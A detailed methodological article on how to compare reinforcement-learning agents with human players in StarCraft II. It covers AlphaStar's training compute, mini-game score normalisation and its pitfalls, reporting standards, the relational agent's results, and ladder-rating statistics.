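The league contained almost 900 players by the end. Each of the twelve agents had 32 TPU chips and about 4,200 ordinary processor cores, and the cores ran 16,000 matches at once for 44 days. The finished agent played its ladder games on a single high-end consumer graphics card.

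The published figures allow a rough estimate of the experience this bought. The system processed about 50,000 steps a second for each agent and used each step twice, so about 25,000 a second were new. With an average of 0.37 seconds of play between steps, this comes to

$$25{,}000 \times 0.37 \times 44 = 407{,}000 \text{ days} \approx 1{,}100 \text{ years}$$

for each agent, and about 13,000 years for all twelve. According to the 2013 study, professionals practise six to nine hours a day, six days a week, and often have a decade or more of experience with such games. Ten years at the upper end of that range is about 28,000 hours, or 3.2 years of continuous play. Each AlphaStar agent had roughly 350 times as much, and began with its imitation of human games.

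#### Training without human games

Vinyals and colleagues also tested how much the human data contributed. They used the same reduced training as in their tests of action limits, 10 billion steps or about a tenth of the full run. They rated the agents on a scale where a player that does nothing gets 0, the easiest built-in AI gets 418, and level 7 of the built-in AI gets 603.

| Use of human data | Rating |
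|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only, no reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 1,020 |
| The same, with a penalty for moving away from human play | 1,400 |
| The same, with rewards for following human strategies | 1,540 |

Without human data, the agent ended up well below the easiest built-in AI. Human data also mattered after imitation. Reinforcement learning alone added only 84 points to the imitating agent, while the penalty and the rewards added another 520. Vinyals and colleagues explain this with the example of an agent that has learned to fight with ground units. If it tries aircraft, it uses them badly at first and loses more games, so ordinary training steers it away from them. Rewarding the agent for copying a human player's build order makes it keep trying them.

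The no-data agent might have caught up somewhat with ten times the training. But the result still means that AlphaStar's ladder rank can't show how quickly a program learns StarCraft II by itself.

### How people get better at StarCraft II

The main measure in the 2013 study was *action latency*, the time between moving the screen to a new place and doing something there. It averaged about 0.7 seconds. Bronze players typically took five seconds to look at a place, act and move on, while professionals took about half as long. Both groups gave roughly the same number of orders per stop, so the better players mostly did the same things faster.

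Thompson and colleagues then trained statistical models to distinguish players two leagues apart, using 15 measures such as latency, APM and hotkey use. Latency was one of the two best predictors in four of the five comparisons, but APM was more informative between Diamond players and professionals. The rate of building workers helped separate the lower leagues but not the top ones, presumably because Diamond players already build them without thinking.

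When the researchers compared only the two extremes, Bronze and professional, selecting units with hotkeys looked much more important than latency. But latency had mattered more in every comparison below the professional level. Studies that test only a novice and a grandmaster, as SC2LE did, can go wrong in the same way, because a skill that separates those two may not be the one an average player lacks.

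The 2013 study used one game per person, so it couldn't show how any individual improved, but the 2023 study could because it followed 107 players over about 20,000 hours of play. An extra 1,000 games, or about 250 hours, was associated with an improvement of roughly 1.3 leagues. At that rate, getting from Bronze to Diamond would take about 3,100 games, or 770 hours. This is a rough guide, because progress may not be steady and Thompson and colleagues estimated the league from a player's latency, not from wins. All 22 beginners in the Polish laboratory study improved in APM, latency and hotkey use, but at very different rates.

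### The same task for both learners

Few studies have followed people and reinforcement-learning agents from their first attempt at the same task. *Comparing Reinforcement Learning and Human Learning using the Game of Hidden Rules* (Pulick, Menkov and colleagues, 2023) does this with a simple puzzle. Players move coloured shapes from a board into four buckets, and a hidden rule determines which moves the game accepts. About 25 people tried each rule, and the researchers ran each of two learning algorithms 50 times per rule, starting from random networks.

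People found the four basic rules about equally hard, and only one of the six pairs of rules differed significantly. For the algorithms, all six pairs differed, and sorting by shape was by far the hardest rule, probably because the algorithms received each board position separately, so a star in one corner had nothing in common with a star in another. The researchers then loosened the rules so that more moves were correct. This made every rule easier for the algorithms but made the rules about sequences harder for people, perhaps because people could then learn less about the rule from a correct move.

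The experiment can't show who learned faster, because the researchers measured people by when they first made ten correct moves in a row and algorithms by their total number of errors. People had only a few minutes, while one algorithm had 4,000 rounds and the other 60,000. A StarCraft II study could avoid the mismatch in measures by using the same criterion for both, such as hours of play before the first five wins in a row.

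Truong, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *PlayTrain*, did use one scale. They gave 20 people 100 seconds on each of eight small video games, told them only the controls, and trained two standard algorithms on the same game files. The better algorithm reached the average human score after 1 million steps in a Flappy Bird clone and after 81 million in the platform game CoinRun. If each step is one frame at 60 frames a second, that is 4.6 hours of play for the Flappy Bird clone and almost 16 days for CoinRun. In two of the eight games, neither algorithm reached the human average.

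### Equal practice, equal skill or the whole curve

Studies can match the two sides' practice, match their skill and compare the practice, or record the whole course of learning. Here are invented scores for a person and an agent in one StarCraft II mini-game:

| Practice | Person | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 60 | 2 |
| 30 hours | 100 | 10 |
| 2 years | not tested | 100 |
| 6.8 years | not tested | 130 |

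With *equal practice* of 30 hours, the person wins by 100 to 10. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021) describes a test of this kind, in which agents get 100,000 steps on each Atari game, or about two hours of play, about as much as the human players had. DQN, an earlier DeepMind agent, had about 925 hours per game. Equal practice is easy to explain, but the result depends on the amount of practice. After 20 minutes an SC2LE-style agent has made about 3,400 decisions and still acts almost at random, so all such agents would look equally bad. Thousands of hours would suit the agent better, but few people can practice that long.

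With *equal skill*, the study sets a target score and counts how long each side takes to reach it. In the example, the agent needs two years to reach 100 points and the person needs 30 hours, a ratio of about 580. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) reports that its agent passed the human benchmark in all 57 Atari games within 390 million frames, or about 1,800 hours of play per game. The agent took far longer on some games than others, and hard-to-explore ones such as *Montezuma's Revenge* were among the last it passed. The ratio also changes with the target, because people improve quickly at first and then slow down.

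Leaving out learners who never reach the target makes a group look faster than it is. Pulick and colleagues instead gave them a value worse than anyone's measured result and compared ranks, so that the exact value didn't matter. A simpler way to account for these learners is to report the share of people and training runs that reached the target.

A *whole learning curve* shows each side's score after every amount of practice, so readers can work out both other comparisons from it. In *Learn2Play Bench*, Claude Opus 5 in its own coding software had the highest average of any agent over all attempts, at 62.3, compared with 53.5 for the top students. But the top students improved faster, by 7.3 points per attempt compared with 6.6, and reached a slightly higher peak. In games that stayed the same between attempts, students varied their moves more, while agents more often repeated what had worked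 before, which helps explain the students' faster improvement and higher peak. After a bad attempt, a leading student set a personal best on the next one 33% of the time, compared with 22% for the agents.

Learning curves take the most effort to collect, because people have to play for long enough to show where they level off, and those who get bored and leave are probably not the fastest improvers. A practical StarCraft II study could follow 25 beginners for 30 hours, test them on the same maps after 20 minutes, 2 hours, 10 hours and 30 hours, and test at least 25 training runs at those points and then at every tenfold increase in practice. It should plot practice on a logarithmic scale, since 20 minutes and 6.8 years don't fit on an ordinary one, and show the individual curves as well as the average. If half the beginners jump from 20 to 100 points after two hours and the other half after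 ten, the average shows a gradual improvement that none of them had.

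## Putting mini-game scores on one scale

Ten points mean something different in each mini-game. In *DefeatRoaches*, a player earns them by killing one Roach. In *CollectMineralsAndGas*, a single worker earns them in two trips. In *MoveToBeacon*, they are more than a third of the grandmaster's score. To compare an agent with people across all seven games, researchers have to convert the scores to a common scale, usually a percentage of a human score. That percentage depends heavily on which human they choose and which score they count as zero.

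### The scores from 2017

Vinyals and colleagues published the scores that most later work refers to. These are averages:

| Mini-game | Random play | Random search | Novice | Grandmaster | Best trained agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *MoveToBeacon* | 1 | 25 | 26 | 28 | 26 |
| *CollectMineralShards* | 17 | 32 | 133 | 177 | 104 |
| *FindAndDefeatZerglings* | 4 | 21 | 46 | 61 | 49 |
| *DefeatRoaches* | 1 | 51 | 41 | 215 | 101 |
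| *DefeatZerglingsAndBanelings* | 23 | 55 | 729 | 727 | 96 |
| *CollectMineralsAndGas* | 12 | 2,318 | 6,880 | 7,566 | 3,978 |
| *BuildMarines* | under 1 | 8 | 138 | 133 | 6 |

Random play picks any available action with equal probability. For random search, a stronger baseline, the researchers created many untrained networks, let each play 20 games and kept the one with the highest average score. The last column gives the highest average that any of the three trained network designs reached, and the winning design differs from game to game.

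In *BuildMarines*, random search, which picks the best of many untrained networks, made more marines than any trained agent, even after 600 million steps of training.

### The human-normalised score

The *human-normalised score* sets random play to 0% and a chosen human to 100%:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{agent} - \text{random}}{\text{human} - \text{random}}$$

Researchers who train agents on Atari games have long used the same formula. It subtracts the random-play score because agents can earn points in some games without any skill. Marines moving at random in *CollectMineralShards* still collect 17 shards, which would count as 10% of the grandmaster's score without the subtraction. In *CollectMineralsAndGas*, random play would get only 0.2%.

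The network that Vinyals and colleagues called FullyConv averaged 100 in *DefeatRoaches*. Compared with the novice, it gets

$$\frac{100 - 1}{41 - 1} = \frac{99}{40} \approx 248\%$$

and compared with the grandmaster

$$\frac{100 - 1}{215 - 1} = \frac{99}{214} \approx 46\%.$$

A percentage that doesn't name the human is therefore close to useless.

The scores also depend on which baseline counts as zero. Random search might seem fairer than random play because it also required no learning, but using it in *DefeatRoaches* reverses the scale when the novice's score counts as 100%. Random search averaged 51, ten points more than the novice, so the denominator becomes 41 − 51 = −10. FullyConv then scores 49/(−10), or −490%. A better agent that averaged 150 would get −990%, while one as weak as the novice would get 100%. The formula still works with the grandmaster's score as 100%, but FullyConv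 drops from 46% to 30%.

Random play is therefore the safer choice for the scale's zero point. Random search is still useful as another player on the scale. It reaches 125% of the novice level in *DefeatRoaches*, which shows that the novice's score was easy to beat.

*MoveToBeacon* has a different problem, because nearly everyone scores near the maximum. If random play is 0% and the grandmaster's score is 100%, the untrained network from random search gets 89%. If random search is 0% instead, only three points separate it from the grandmaster, so one extra beacon is worth 33 percentage points. Vinyals and colleagues describe the game as a unit test, a simple check that a program works, which is a good reason to leave it out of any average.

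### One number for seven games

Here are the best trained agents of 2017 on the human-normalised scale, with random play as zero:

| Mini-game | Compared with the novice | Compared with the grandmaster |
|---|---|---|
| *MoveToBeacon* | 100% | 93% |
| *CollectMineralShards* | 75% | 54% |
| *FindAndDefeatZerglings* | 107% | 79% |
| *DefeatRoaches* | 250% | 47% |
| *DefeatZerglingsAndBanelings* | 10% | 10% |
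| *CollectMineralsAndGas* | 58% | 53% |
| *BuildMarines* | about 4% | about 4% |

*DefeatRoaches* raises the average in the novice column from 59% to 86%, which sounds close to human level, because one novice happened to play that game badly.

Other averages are less affected by any single game. The median, the middle value of the seven, is 75%. Dropping the highest and lowest values and averaging the other five gives 70%. With dozens of tasks, researchers often use the *interquartile mean*, which averages only the middle half of the scores.

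The median would stay at 75% even if the agents had made 90 marines in *BuildMarines* instead of six. A robust average is barely affected by unusual failures or successes, so it hides the failure in *BuildMarines*, which is among the most interesting results of 2017. A study should print the score for every game next to the average.

### Faults in the human scores

Each human column in the 2017 table is one person. The novice was a game tester at DeepMind, who may not be a typical beginner. Suppose that novices' scores in *DefeatRoaches* have a standard deviation of 20 points. One novice's score of 41 is then consistent with a true average anywhere from about 1 to 81. At 81, FullyConv's 248% would shrink to 124%. At 1, the average novice would be no better than random play, and FullyConv's score would be infinite. If 25 novices averaged 41, the range would narrow to 33 to 49 points, and FullyConv's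 score would be between 206% and 309%. That range is still wide, but all of it is above 100%, so the agent beat the average novice.

Another weakness of the grandmaster's scores is that, in four of the seven games, they probably come from a single attempt. In these games, the grandmaster's average equals the best score: 28 in *MoveToBeacon*, 61 in *FindAndDefeatZerglings*, 7,566 in *CollectMineralsAndGas* and 133 in *BuildMarines*. A player could collect 28 beacons every time, but would be unlikely to score exactly 7,566 twice when gathering resources. The novice's average and best scores differ in all seven games, so the novice must have played each more than once.

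This makes the novice's win in *BuildMarines*, 138 marines to 133, hard to interpret. The novice's best game was 142. The grandmaster might have made 145 on a second try, having seen how the scenario worked. Or ladder experience may not help in a scenario that allows only a few actions. On these scores, an agent that made 135 marines would rank above the grandmaster and below the novice.

*DefeatZerglingsAndBanelings* has the same problem, with scores of 729 for the novice and 727 for the grandmaster. Testing more people, with the same number of attempts each, would show whether the tie is real. If it is, the game can still be used to tell whether an agent reaches human level, but not how skilled a human it matches.

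### The best of 100 runs and the best of 100 games

Each agent score in the table is the best of 100 training runs, while the human scores were not selected this way. Picking the best of 100 exaggerates the result even if all 100 are equally good. Ring (2018) trained *Reaver*, a copy of the 2017 agent, on a laptop and reports a standard deviation of 43.5 points between single games of *DefeatRoaches*. An average over 30 games therefore has a standard error of about 8 points. The luckiest of 100 equally good agents typically scores about 2.5 standard errors too high, which is 20 points here. Choosing the best agent on one set of games and scoring it on new ones removes this bias and takes little extra computation.

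The larger problem is that the other 99 runs go unreported. Prins (2023), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Micro Battles in StarCraft 2*, trained a small agent on the same mini-game, and about half of his test runs got stuck. Early in training, an agent usually loses all nine marines without killing anything, which scores −9. Standing still and avoiding the Roaches scores 0, so the agents in these runs learned to hide until time ran out. Their human-normalised scores would be slightly below zero. Reporting only the best result would hide these failures.

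*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in StarCraft II with Human Expertise in Subgoals Selection* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2020) reports scores for both the best and the worst of its five *BuildMarines* agents, which averaged 6.7 and 0.1 marines. To show how a method usually performs, and not just its luckiest result, researchers should fix the settings, train again from several new random starting points and report the results of every run.

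Maximum scores are even more misleading. In *DefeatRoaches*, the third network design from 2017 had nearly the same best score as the grandmaster (373 against 363), but its average was less than half as high (98 against 215). In *MoveToBeacon*, FullyConv's best score was 45 against the grandmaster's 28, but FullyConv averaged only 26.

A maximum score tends to rise with the number of games, so comparing maximums favors whoever plays most. Maximums are especially misleading in *DefeatRoaches*, where a lucky first round leaves more marines for the next. Prins's agent averaged 53 over 1,000 games, with a best score of 252. Ring's agent averaged 72.5 over 100 games, with a best score of 283. If peak performance matters, researchers can give people and agents ten attempts each and compare their best scores.

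### What a report should contain

Every score needs a margin of error, and the number of games needed for a small margin depends on the task. With Ring's standard deviations, 30 games are enough to estimate an agent's average score in *MoveToBeacon* to within 0.7 points. In *DefeatRoaches*, the margin after 30 games is 16 points, and reducing it to 5 points would take about 300 games.

A human-normalised score has errors in both the agent's and the human's average. Researchers can estimate the resulting uncertainty by *bootstrapping*. If they tested 25 people, they draw 25 at random from that group, with repeats allowed, and resample the training runs in the same way. They compute the score from this draw, repeat this 10,000 times and report the range that holds the middle 95% of the results. The method works badly with few people and not at all with one, because every draw then returns the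 same person.

Win rates, even perfect ones, also need margins of error. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an agent for a simple online strategy game that beat an earlier program in all 13 of their games. The 95% lower bound for its true win rate is 79%, because an agent that wins 79% of its games will win 13 in a row about one time in twenty. Against all opponents on the game's ladder, it won 946 of 1,147 games, a win rate of 82.5% with a margin of 2.2 points either way.

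Volz and Naujoks (2020), in *Towards Game-Playing AI Benchmarks via Performance Reporting Standards*, propose that researchers describe in detail the problem, the program and how they measured performance. The guidelines call for the scores of human players and of simple programs, such as one that plays at random, because a score means little without them. Volz and Naujoks also want researchers to state the computing resources, any human knowledge built into the program, the number of trials and the averaging method. For tests that other laboratories will reuse, they prefer absolute measures, such as points or a win rate against fixed opponents, so that researchers can compare a new agent without rerunning the old ones.

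The guidelines are deliberately abstract, and they leave the number of trials open because it depends on how much results vary. Someone still has to turn them into a checklist for StarCraft II. For the mini-games, it would include the game version, the map file, the interface, the number of people and their experience, the number of games per person, the number of training runs, and averages with standard deviations for both people and training runs. The 2017 table is missing several of these.

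Volz and Naujoks also describe averaging each player's rank. This avoids the trouble with dividing by human scores but ignores the size of the differences, so a win by one point counts as much as a win by a hundred.

### The relational agent

A year after SC2LE came out, *Relational Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zambaldi, Raposo and colleagues, 2018) reported that a DeepMind agent had beaten the grandmaster's average score on four of the seven mini-games. The agent's network contains a *relational module*, which computes how the things on the map relate to each other.

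The network first condenses the screen and minimap into a grid of 8 by 8 cells. It treats each of the 64 cells as an *entity*, a list of numbers that describes what is in that part of the view. From each entity it computes three further lists, called the query, the key and the value. To update one entity, it compares that entity's query with the keys of all 64 by multiplying matching numbers and adding up the products. It then turns the 64 results into weights that add up to one, and uses them to take a weighted average of the values. For all entities at once, this is

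$$\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V,$$

where $Q$, $K$ and $V$ hold the queries, keys and values, $d$ is the length of a key, and softmax is the function that produces the weights. If a marine's cell had only three cells to compare itself with and the results were 2, 1 and 0, the weights would be 67%, 24% and 9%. Language models use the same mechanism, called attention.

Each layer of an ordinary image network combines a cell only with its neighbours, so information needs several layers to cross the map. With attention, the network can relate a marine on the left edge to a mineral shard on the right in one step. This should help in *CollectMineralShards*, where the player must divide the shards between two marines. The network can repeat the step to pick up relations among more than two things.

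To measure what the module contributes, Zambaldi and colleagues also trained a control agent with ordinary image layers in its place.

| Mini-game | Relational agent | Control agent | Relational agent compared with the novice | Relational agent compared with the grandmaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *MoveToBeacon* | 27 | 27 | 104% | 96% |
| *CollectMineralShards* | 196 | 187 | 154% | 112% |
| *FindAndDefeatZerglings* | 62 | 61 | 138% | 102% |
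| *DefeatRoaches* | 303 | 295 | 755% | 141% |
| *DefeatZerglingsAndBanelings* | 736 | 602 | 101% | 101% |
| *CollectMineralsAndGas* | 4,906 | 5,055 | 71% | 65% |
| *BuildMarines* | 123 | 120 | 89% | 92% |

The control agent improved almost as much as the relational agent, so most of the progress since 2017 came from changes other than the relational module. Zambaldi and colleagues credit a better learning algorithm, better tuning, longer training and a different way of selecting actions. The module made a large difference only in *DefeatZerglingsAndBanelings*. They write that the relational agent did at least as well as the control in every game, but their table shows the control ahead in *CollectMineralsAndGas*. Ring lists 5,055 as the relational paper's result for that game, as do Xu and colleagues, but that is the control agent's score.

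The comparison uses the human scores from 2017, so the faults in those scores also affect the claim about the grandmaster. This leaves open how reliable each of the four wins is.

- *CollectMineralShards* is a clear win. The agent's average of 196 is well above the grandmaster's best game, 179, and Ring's agent varied by only about 11 points from game to game.
- *DefeatRoaches* is a likely win. The gap is 88 points, but the grandmaster's own games varied widely, with an average of 215 and a best of 363. If the grandmaster played five games with a standard deviation of 100 points, the margin of error on the gap would be about 97.
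- *DefeatZerglingsAndBanelings* is a tie. Nine points separate the averages, and the grandmaster's best game was 121 points above the grandmaster's average.
- *FindAndDefeatZerglings* is also a tie. The agent is one point ahead of what was probably a single human game.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Relational Inductive Biases* (Zambaldi, Raposo and colleagues, 2019), the conference version of the paper, repeats the claim of four wins. The evidence is closer to a clear lead in one or two mini-games and a tie in two. The agents' averages come from 30 games each, which Prins considers very few compared with the amount of training.

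The agent also lost to the novice in *CollectMineralsAndGas* and *BuildMarines*, the two games about building an economy, where early investment raises the score minutes later. In the movement and fighting games, where quick, precise orders score points directly, the agent matched or beat the grandmaster. An average over all seven games hides this split. Relative to the grandmaster, the agent's mean and median scores are both 101%, which makes it look like an all-round expert. Relative to the novice, its median is 104% and its mean is 202%, again because of the novice's weak *DefeatRoaches* score.

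Average ranks are just as sensitive to small changes in score. Ranking the novice, the grandmaster, the best 2017 agent and the relational agent in each game gives the relational agent the best average rank, 1.71 against the grandmaster's 1.86. The grandmaster would have ranked best by defeating two more Zerglings in *FindAndDefeatZerglings*.

### Results since 2018

The 2018 scores were still far ahead when Prins compared agents in 2023. Later work on the mini-games mostly focused on how much an agent can learn on ordinary hardware.

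| Mini-game | Best agent of 2017 | Relational agent, 2018 | Ring, 2018 | Prins, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *FindAndDefeatZerglings* | 49 | 62 | 22 | 16 |
| *DefeatRoaches* | 101 | 303 | 73 | 53 |
| *DefeatZerglingsAndBanelings* | 96 | 736 | 57 | 131 |

Prins trained each agent on one home computer in 6 to 14 hours. His agent scored 131 after about eight days of game time, beating all three 2017 designs, which had 6.8 years per run. But it had easier controls, because it never had to move a camera and could give each marine its own order up to 84 times a minute, or 756 orders a minute for nine marines. His 131 and the 2017 score of 96 are therefore scores on different tasks.

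Xu and colleagues worked on the two economic games. They split each into steps, such as building a Supply Depot and then a Barracks, and trained the agent on one step at a time, with 10 million samples instead of 600 million. They describe their agent's 6.7 marines as more than twice the best 2017 result, which they give as 3. That was FullyConv's score, but another 2017 design averaged 6 and random search averaged 8. In *CollectMineralsAndGas* their agent gathered 479, far below random search's 2,318. These scores are too low on the human scale to show much, since 6.7 marines is about 5% of the novice's total, though the method may well learn faster than its rivals.

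So Panda and colleagues' claim that simple agents already reach top scores in the mini-games fits the movement and fighting games better than the economic ones. In *CollectMineralsAndGas*, even the control agent's 5,055 is only two thirds of the grandmaster's score, and no later result here comes close to the grandmaster's.

Researchers who work with language models have largely moved to other tests. In *JEV-Star*, Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had GPT-6 Astra write plans for a faster model called JEV, which chose each unit's actions. The pair won both its full games against level 7 of the built-in AI. It was also tested on 35 small battle maps, with three attempts on each. The pair won 7 of the 105 attempts and JEV alone won 3, a difference that could easily be chance. The pair destroyed an average of 37.7% of enemy units, compared with 16.5% for JEV alone, and by this measure it did better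 on 25 maps and worse on three.

The share of enemies destroyed runs from 0% to 100% on every map, so it needs no human scores to set the scale, and it captures progress that a count of wins misses. But it can overstate a losing agent's performance, as on one map where the share rose from zero to 67% without a single win. Without human scores, nobody knows whether 37.7% is poor or respectable on these maps. GPT-6 wrote one plan per map and reused it for all three attempts, so the 105 battles provide less independent evidence than their number suggests.

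*RTSGameBench* (2026), a test in another strategy game, includes a human baseline, in which the person plays through the same interface as the models and gets the same observations. Its mini-game scores are wins over 30 runs at each of three difficulty levels, so the win rate at each level has a margin of error of up to 18 percentage points.

### Time needed to reach a fixed score

An equal-skill comparison, which measures how much practice each side needs to reach a target score, also provides a common scale. Practice is counted in hours in every mini-game, and the formula does not use the difference between human and random scores, which could be zero or negative.

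If each decision by Ring's agent covered eight frames, as in the 2017 experiments, the agent reached an average of 26 in *MoveToBeacon* after about 56 hours of play and 73 in *DefeatRoaches* after almost two years. A novice reaches the *MoveToBeacon* average within minutes but hadn't reached the *DefeatRoaches* average when Vinyals and colleagues recorded the scores.

As in any equal-skill comparison, some learners never reach the target skill level. The best 2017 agents didn't reach the novice's average score in four of the seven mini-games, so their time to reach it can only be given as "more than 6.8 years", which can't be averaged with the times from the other three games.

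Tuning also changes the result greatly. Ring's first attempt at *MoveToBeacon* took about 4 million decisions, or 17 days of play. After some experimenting, he cut this to 102,000 decisions, or ten hours, with another standard algorithm. Ring's learning contributed as much as the agent's to this 40-fold improvement, and the ten hours exclude his failed attempts.

Xu and colleagues argue that the result depends on the target because people quickly grasp what a mini-game requires but take a long time to perfect their control, while agents are slow to discover the basics and quick to refine them. Ring's training log fits this. His *MoveToBeacon* agent averaged 1.8 after 154,000 decisions, barely better than random play, and 24 after 666,000. A low target therefore makes people look much faster, and a high one narrows the gap. Volz and Naujoks suggest measuring performance after many different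 amounts of training, in effect recording the whole learning curve.

### Estimating difficulty and ability together

School examiners have a way to compare pupils who answered different questions. They estimate the difficulty of each question and the ability of each pupil from the same set of answers. For mini-games, a success could mean reaching a set number of points. The simplest model gives each player an ability $a$ and each task a difficulty $d$, and assumes that

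$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a-d)}}.$$

A player whose ability equals a mini-game's difficulty succeeds half the time. Suppose that typical novices have ability 0, and that 88% of them reach the target in *MoveToBeacon* and 12% reach it in *DefeatRoaches*. The difficulties are then −2 for *MoveToBeacon* and 2 for *DefeatRoaches*. An agent with ability 2 should succeed 98% of the time in *MoveToBeacon* and half the time in *DefeatRoaches*.

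The model handles the ceiling problem well. If everybody succeeds in *MoveToBeacon*, the game has almost no influence on anyone's estimated ability, so researchers don't have to decide whether to leave it out. Players also don't all have to play the same games. But the model needs data from many people, because with only one player, a low score could mean either a hard task or a weak player.

Rating systems such as Elo and MMR also put results on one scale, using matches against opponents instead of scores on tasks. The ratings can depend on the details of the system, so the ladder for the Generals.io agent was recalculated in six ways. The agent came first every time, but with more than 95% confidence in only five.

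The model's weak point on the mini-games is its assumption that each person or agent has a single ability. Suppose half the novices reach the target in *BuildMarines*, which gives it a difficulty of 0, and an agent reaches the target in 95% of its *DefeatRoaches* games but only 2% of its *BuildMarines* games. The two results imply abilities of 4.9 and −3.9. A single estimate would be near 0.9, which predicts success rates of 25% and 72%, both far from the actual rates. The 2017 agents were similarly uneven, scoring 250% of the novice's score in one game and 4% in the other. Separate abilities for fighting and for running an economy would fit them better, but estimating an ability takes several tasks that depend on it, and SC2LE has only two economic mini-games.

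## Rating an agent on the human ladder

For the full game, a ladder rates people and agents on one scale, and nobody has to choose a zero point or a human who counts as 100%. After each game on StarCraft II's ladder, the winner's rating (MMR) rises and the loser's falls, and an agent with an account is rated the same way as everybody else. The agent doesn't have to play everybody, because common opponents link players who never meet. An agent that usually beats Masters players will end up far above the Gold league without playing anyone in it.

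In 2019 Blizzard let AlphaStar play on the European ladder under these rules.

### From a rating gap to a chance of winning

Blizzard also gave Vinyals and colleagues the formula behind the ratings. If a player has rating $r$ and the opponent has rating $r_i$, the player's chance of winning is

$$P(\text{win}) = \Phi\left(\frac{r - r_i}{400\sqrt{2 + u^2 + u_i^2}}\right) \approx \Phi\left(\frac{r - r_i}{568}\right).$$

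$\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a random draw from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below $x$. The two $u$'s are the uncertainties in the two ratings, and range from 0.1 for well-established accounts to 1.0. When both are 0.1, the denominator is $400\sqrt{2.02}$, or about 568.

AlphaStar's final Protoss agent had a rating of 6,275 and its final Zerg agent 5,835, a gap of 440 points. Since 440/568 is 0.775 and $\Phi(0.775)$ is 0.78, the Protoss agent should win about 78% of its games against opponents as strong as the Zerg agent. Other gaps work the same way:

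| Rating lead | Chance of winning |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 100 | 57% |
| 250 | 67% |
| 440 | 78% |
| 568 | 84% |
| 1,000 | 96% |

If one of the two accounts is new and has the highest uncertainty, the denominator grows to 694 and a 440-point lead gives only a 74% chance of winning. The same lead gives a 93% chance under the usual Elo formula, so intuitions from chess can mislead. In both systems, predictions depend on the gap between ratings, not their absolute values. Adding 1,000 points to everyone's rating wouldn't change any prediction, so a player at 6,000 isn't "twice as good" as one at 3,000.

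Vinyals and colleagues checked the formula on the 200 most recent ladder games of TLO, the professional who advised them. They calculated a rating of 6,334, and the average rating the ladder had reported for him was 6,336. They also compared predicted and actual win rates at different rating gaps, and the two closely matched for both AlphaStar and people above 6,000 MMR.

By this measure, TLO was ahead of all three AlphaStar agents. Under the formula, the Protoss agent would have a 46% chance of beating a player with his rating, and the Zerg agent 19%. An earlier version of AlphaStar had beaten him 5–0 in December 2018, but he wasn't playing his usual race.

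### The 2019 test

In July 2019, European players could tick a checkbox to opt in to possible games against AlphaStar, according to Rock Paper Shotgun's *I spoke to Google about their AI*. Most of them did. AlphaStar played only these people, and it used anonymous account names, as people often do. It played on four maps, the minimum that people must select. The ladder chose the map and the opponent for each game. AlphaStar played with its camera and action limits on.

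Vinyals and colleagues tested AlphaStar at three stages of training, with a separate agent for each race:

| Stage | Games per race | Share of ranked players below it |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of human replays only | 30 | 84% |
| After 27 days of league training | 60 | 99.5% |
| After 44 days of league training | 30 | 99.8% |

The European server had roughly 90,000 ranked players. About 180 of them were in the top 0.2%, and about 14,400 were rated higher than the agents trained only to imitate people.

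The first agents, trained only by imitating human players, had ratings of 3,947 for Terran, 3,607 for Protoss and 3,544 for Zerg, an average of 3,699. They had learned mostly from players rated above 3,500, so imitation took them to about the lower end of the group they copied. The final agents had ratings of 6,275 for Protoss, 6,048 for Terran and 5,835 for Zerg, all at grandmaster level.

#### Why the middle stage ended early

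The accounts in the first two stages started without a rating, like any new player's, and the ladder updated their ratings after each game. In the middle stage, players found out which accounts were AlphaStar's. Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II* reports that after 50 games, some players noticed three accounts that had played exactly the same number of games over a similar period. They watched the replays and saw actions that a person could hardly perform. Because the games were no longer anonymous, Vinyals and colleagues stopped the test while the rating was still rising.

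The middle result is therefore probably too low. Korzekwa, who followed the accounts that players suspected, reports that early on they were winning about 90 to 95% of their games. Under the formula, they were 730 to 930 points better than their opponents, so their ratings still had far to rise. Some of the apparent progress between day 27 and day 44 may only be the end of that rise.

In the last stage, DeepMind spread the games over several accounts, switching between them regularly. It gave these accounts random starting ratings based on the middle-stage results, which made the ladder's running estimate less useful. Vinyals and colleagues therefore calculated each final rating afterwards as the number that made all the results most probable.

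Suppose an agent beats a player rated 6,000 and loses to one rated 6,200. If the agent's true rating is 6,100, the chance of this pair of results is 0.57 × 0.57, or 32%. If it is 6,400, the chance is 0.76 × 0.36, or 28%. The best estimate is 6,100, but 6,400 fits almost as well, so two games give very little information about the agent's rating.

### How much 30 games can show

Thirty games say more, but not as much as a four-digit rating suggests. The following estimate isn't from the AlphaStar paper, though it needs only the formula above. Against equal opponents, the win rate over 30 games has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.25/30}$, or 9.1 percentage points. Near a gap of zero, each rating point adds 0.399/568 to the chance of winning, or 0.07 percentage points. Dividing one by the other converts the error into rating points:

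$$\frac{\sqrt{0.25/30}}{0.399/568} = \frac{0.0913}{0.000702} \approx 130.$$

Two standard errors are 260 points, so the Protoss agent's true rating could plausibly be anywhere from about 6,015 to 6,535, and the Zerg agent's from 5,575 to 6,095. The gap between these two agents is probably real, since it is 2.4 times its standard error of about 184 points. The Terran agent is 227 points behind Protoss and 213 ahead of Zerg, and either gap could easily be due to chance. The average of all three ratings, 6,053, is based on 90 games and is more precise, with a margin of about 150 points either way.

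AlphaStar won 61 of its 90 games against high-ranking players (68%), which corresponds to an average lead of about 260 points. Accounting for this lead raises the standard error for each race only slightly, from 130 to 135.

Each agent's thirty games include only about ten against each opposing race, and a rating from ten games has a standard error of 225 points. AlphaStar's Protoss agent won all its games against Terran players, and the formula can't give a best rating for a perfect record because a higher rating always fits it better. A laboratory that wanted each rating to within 100 points would need about 200 games per agent, or 34 hours of play at ten minutes a game.

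### Opponents who come back

In most of these games, AlphaStar played someone who didn't know what their opponent was and had no particular reason to study it. Vinyals and colleagues chose these conditions to keep AlphaStar's strength roughly constant while they measured it. They acknowledge that the test doesn't directly measure how easily people could exploit AlphaStar if they played it repeatedly.

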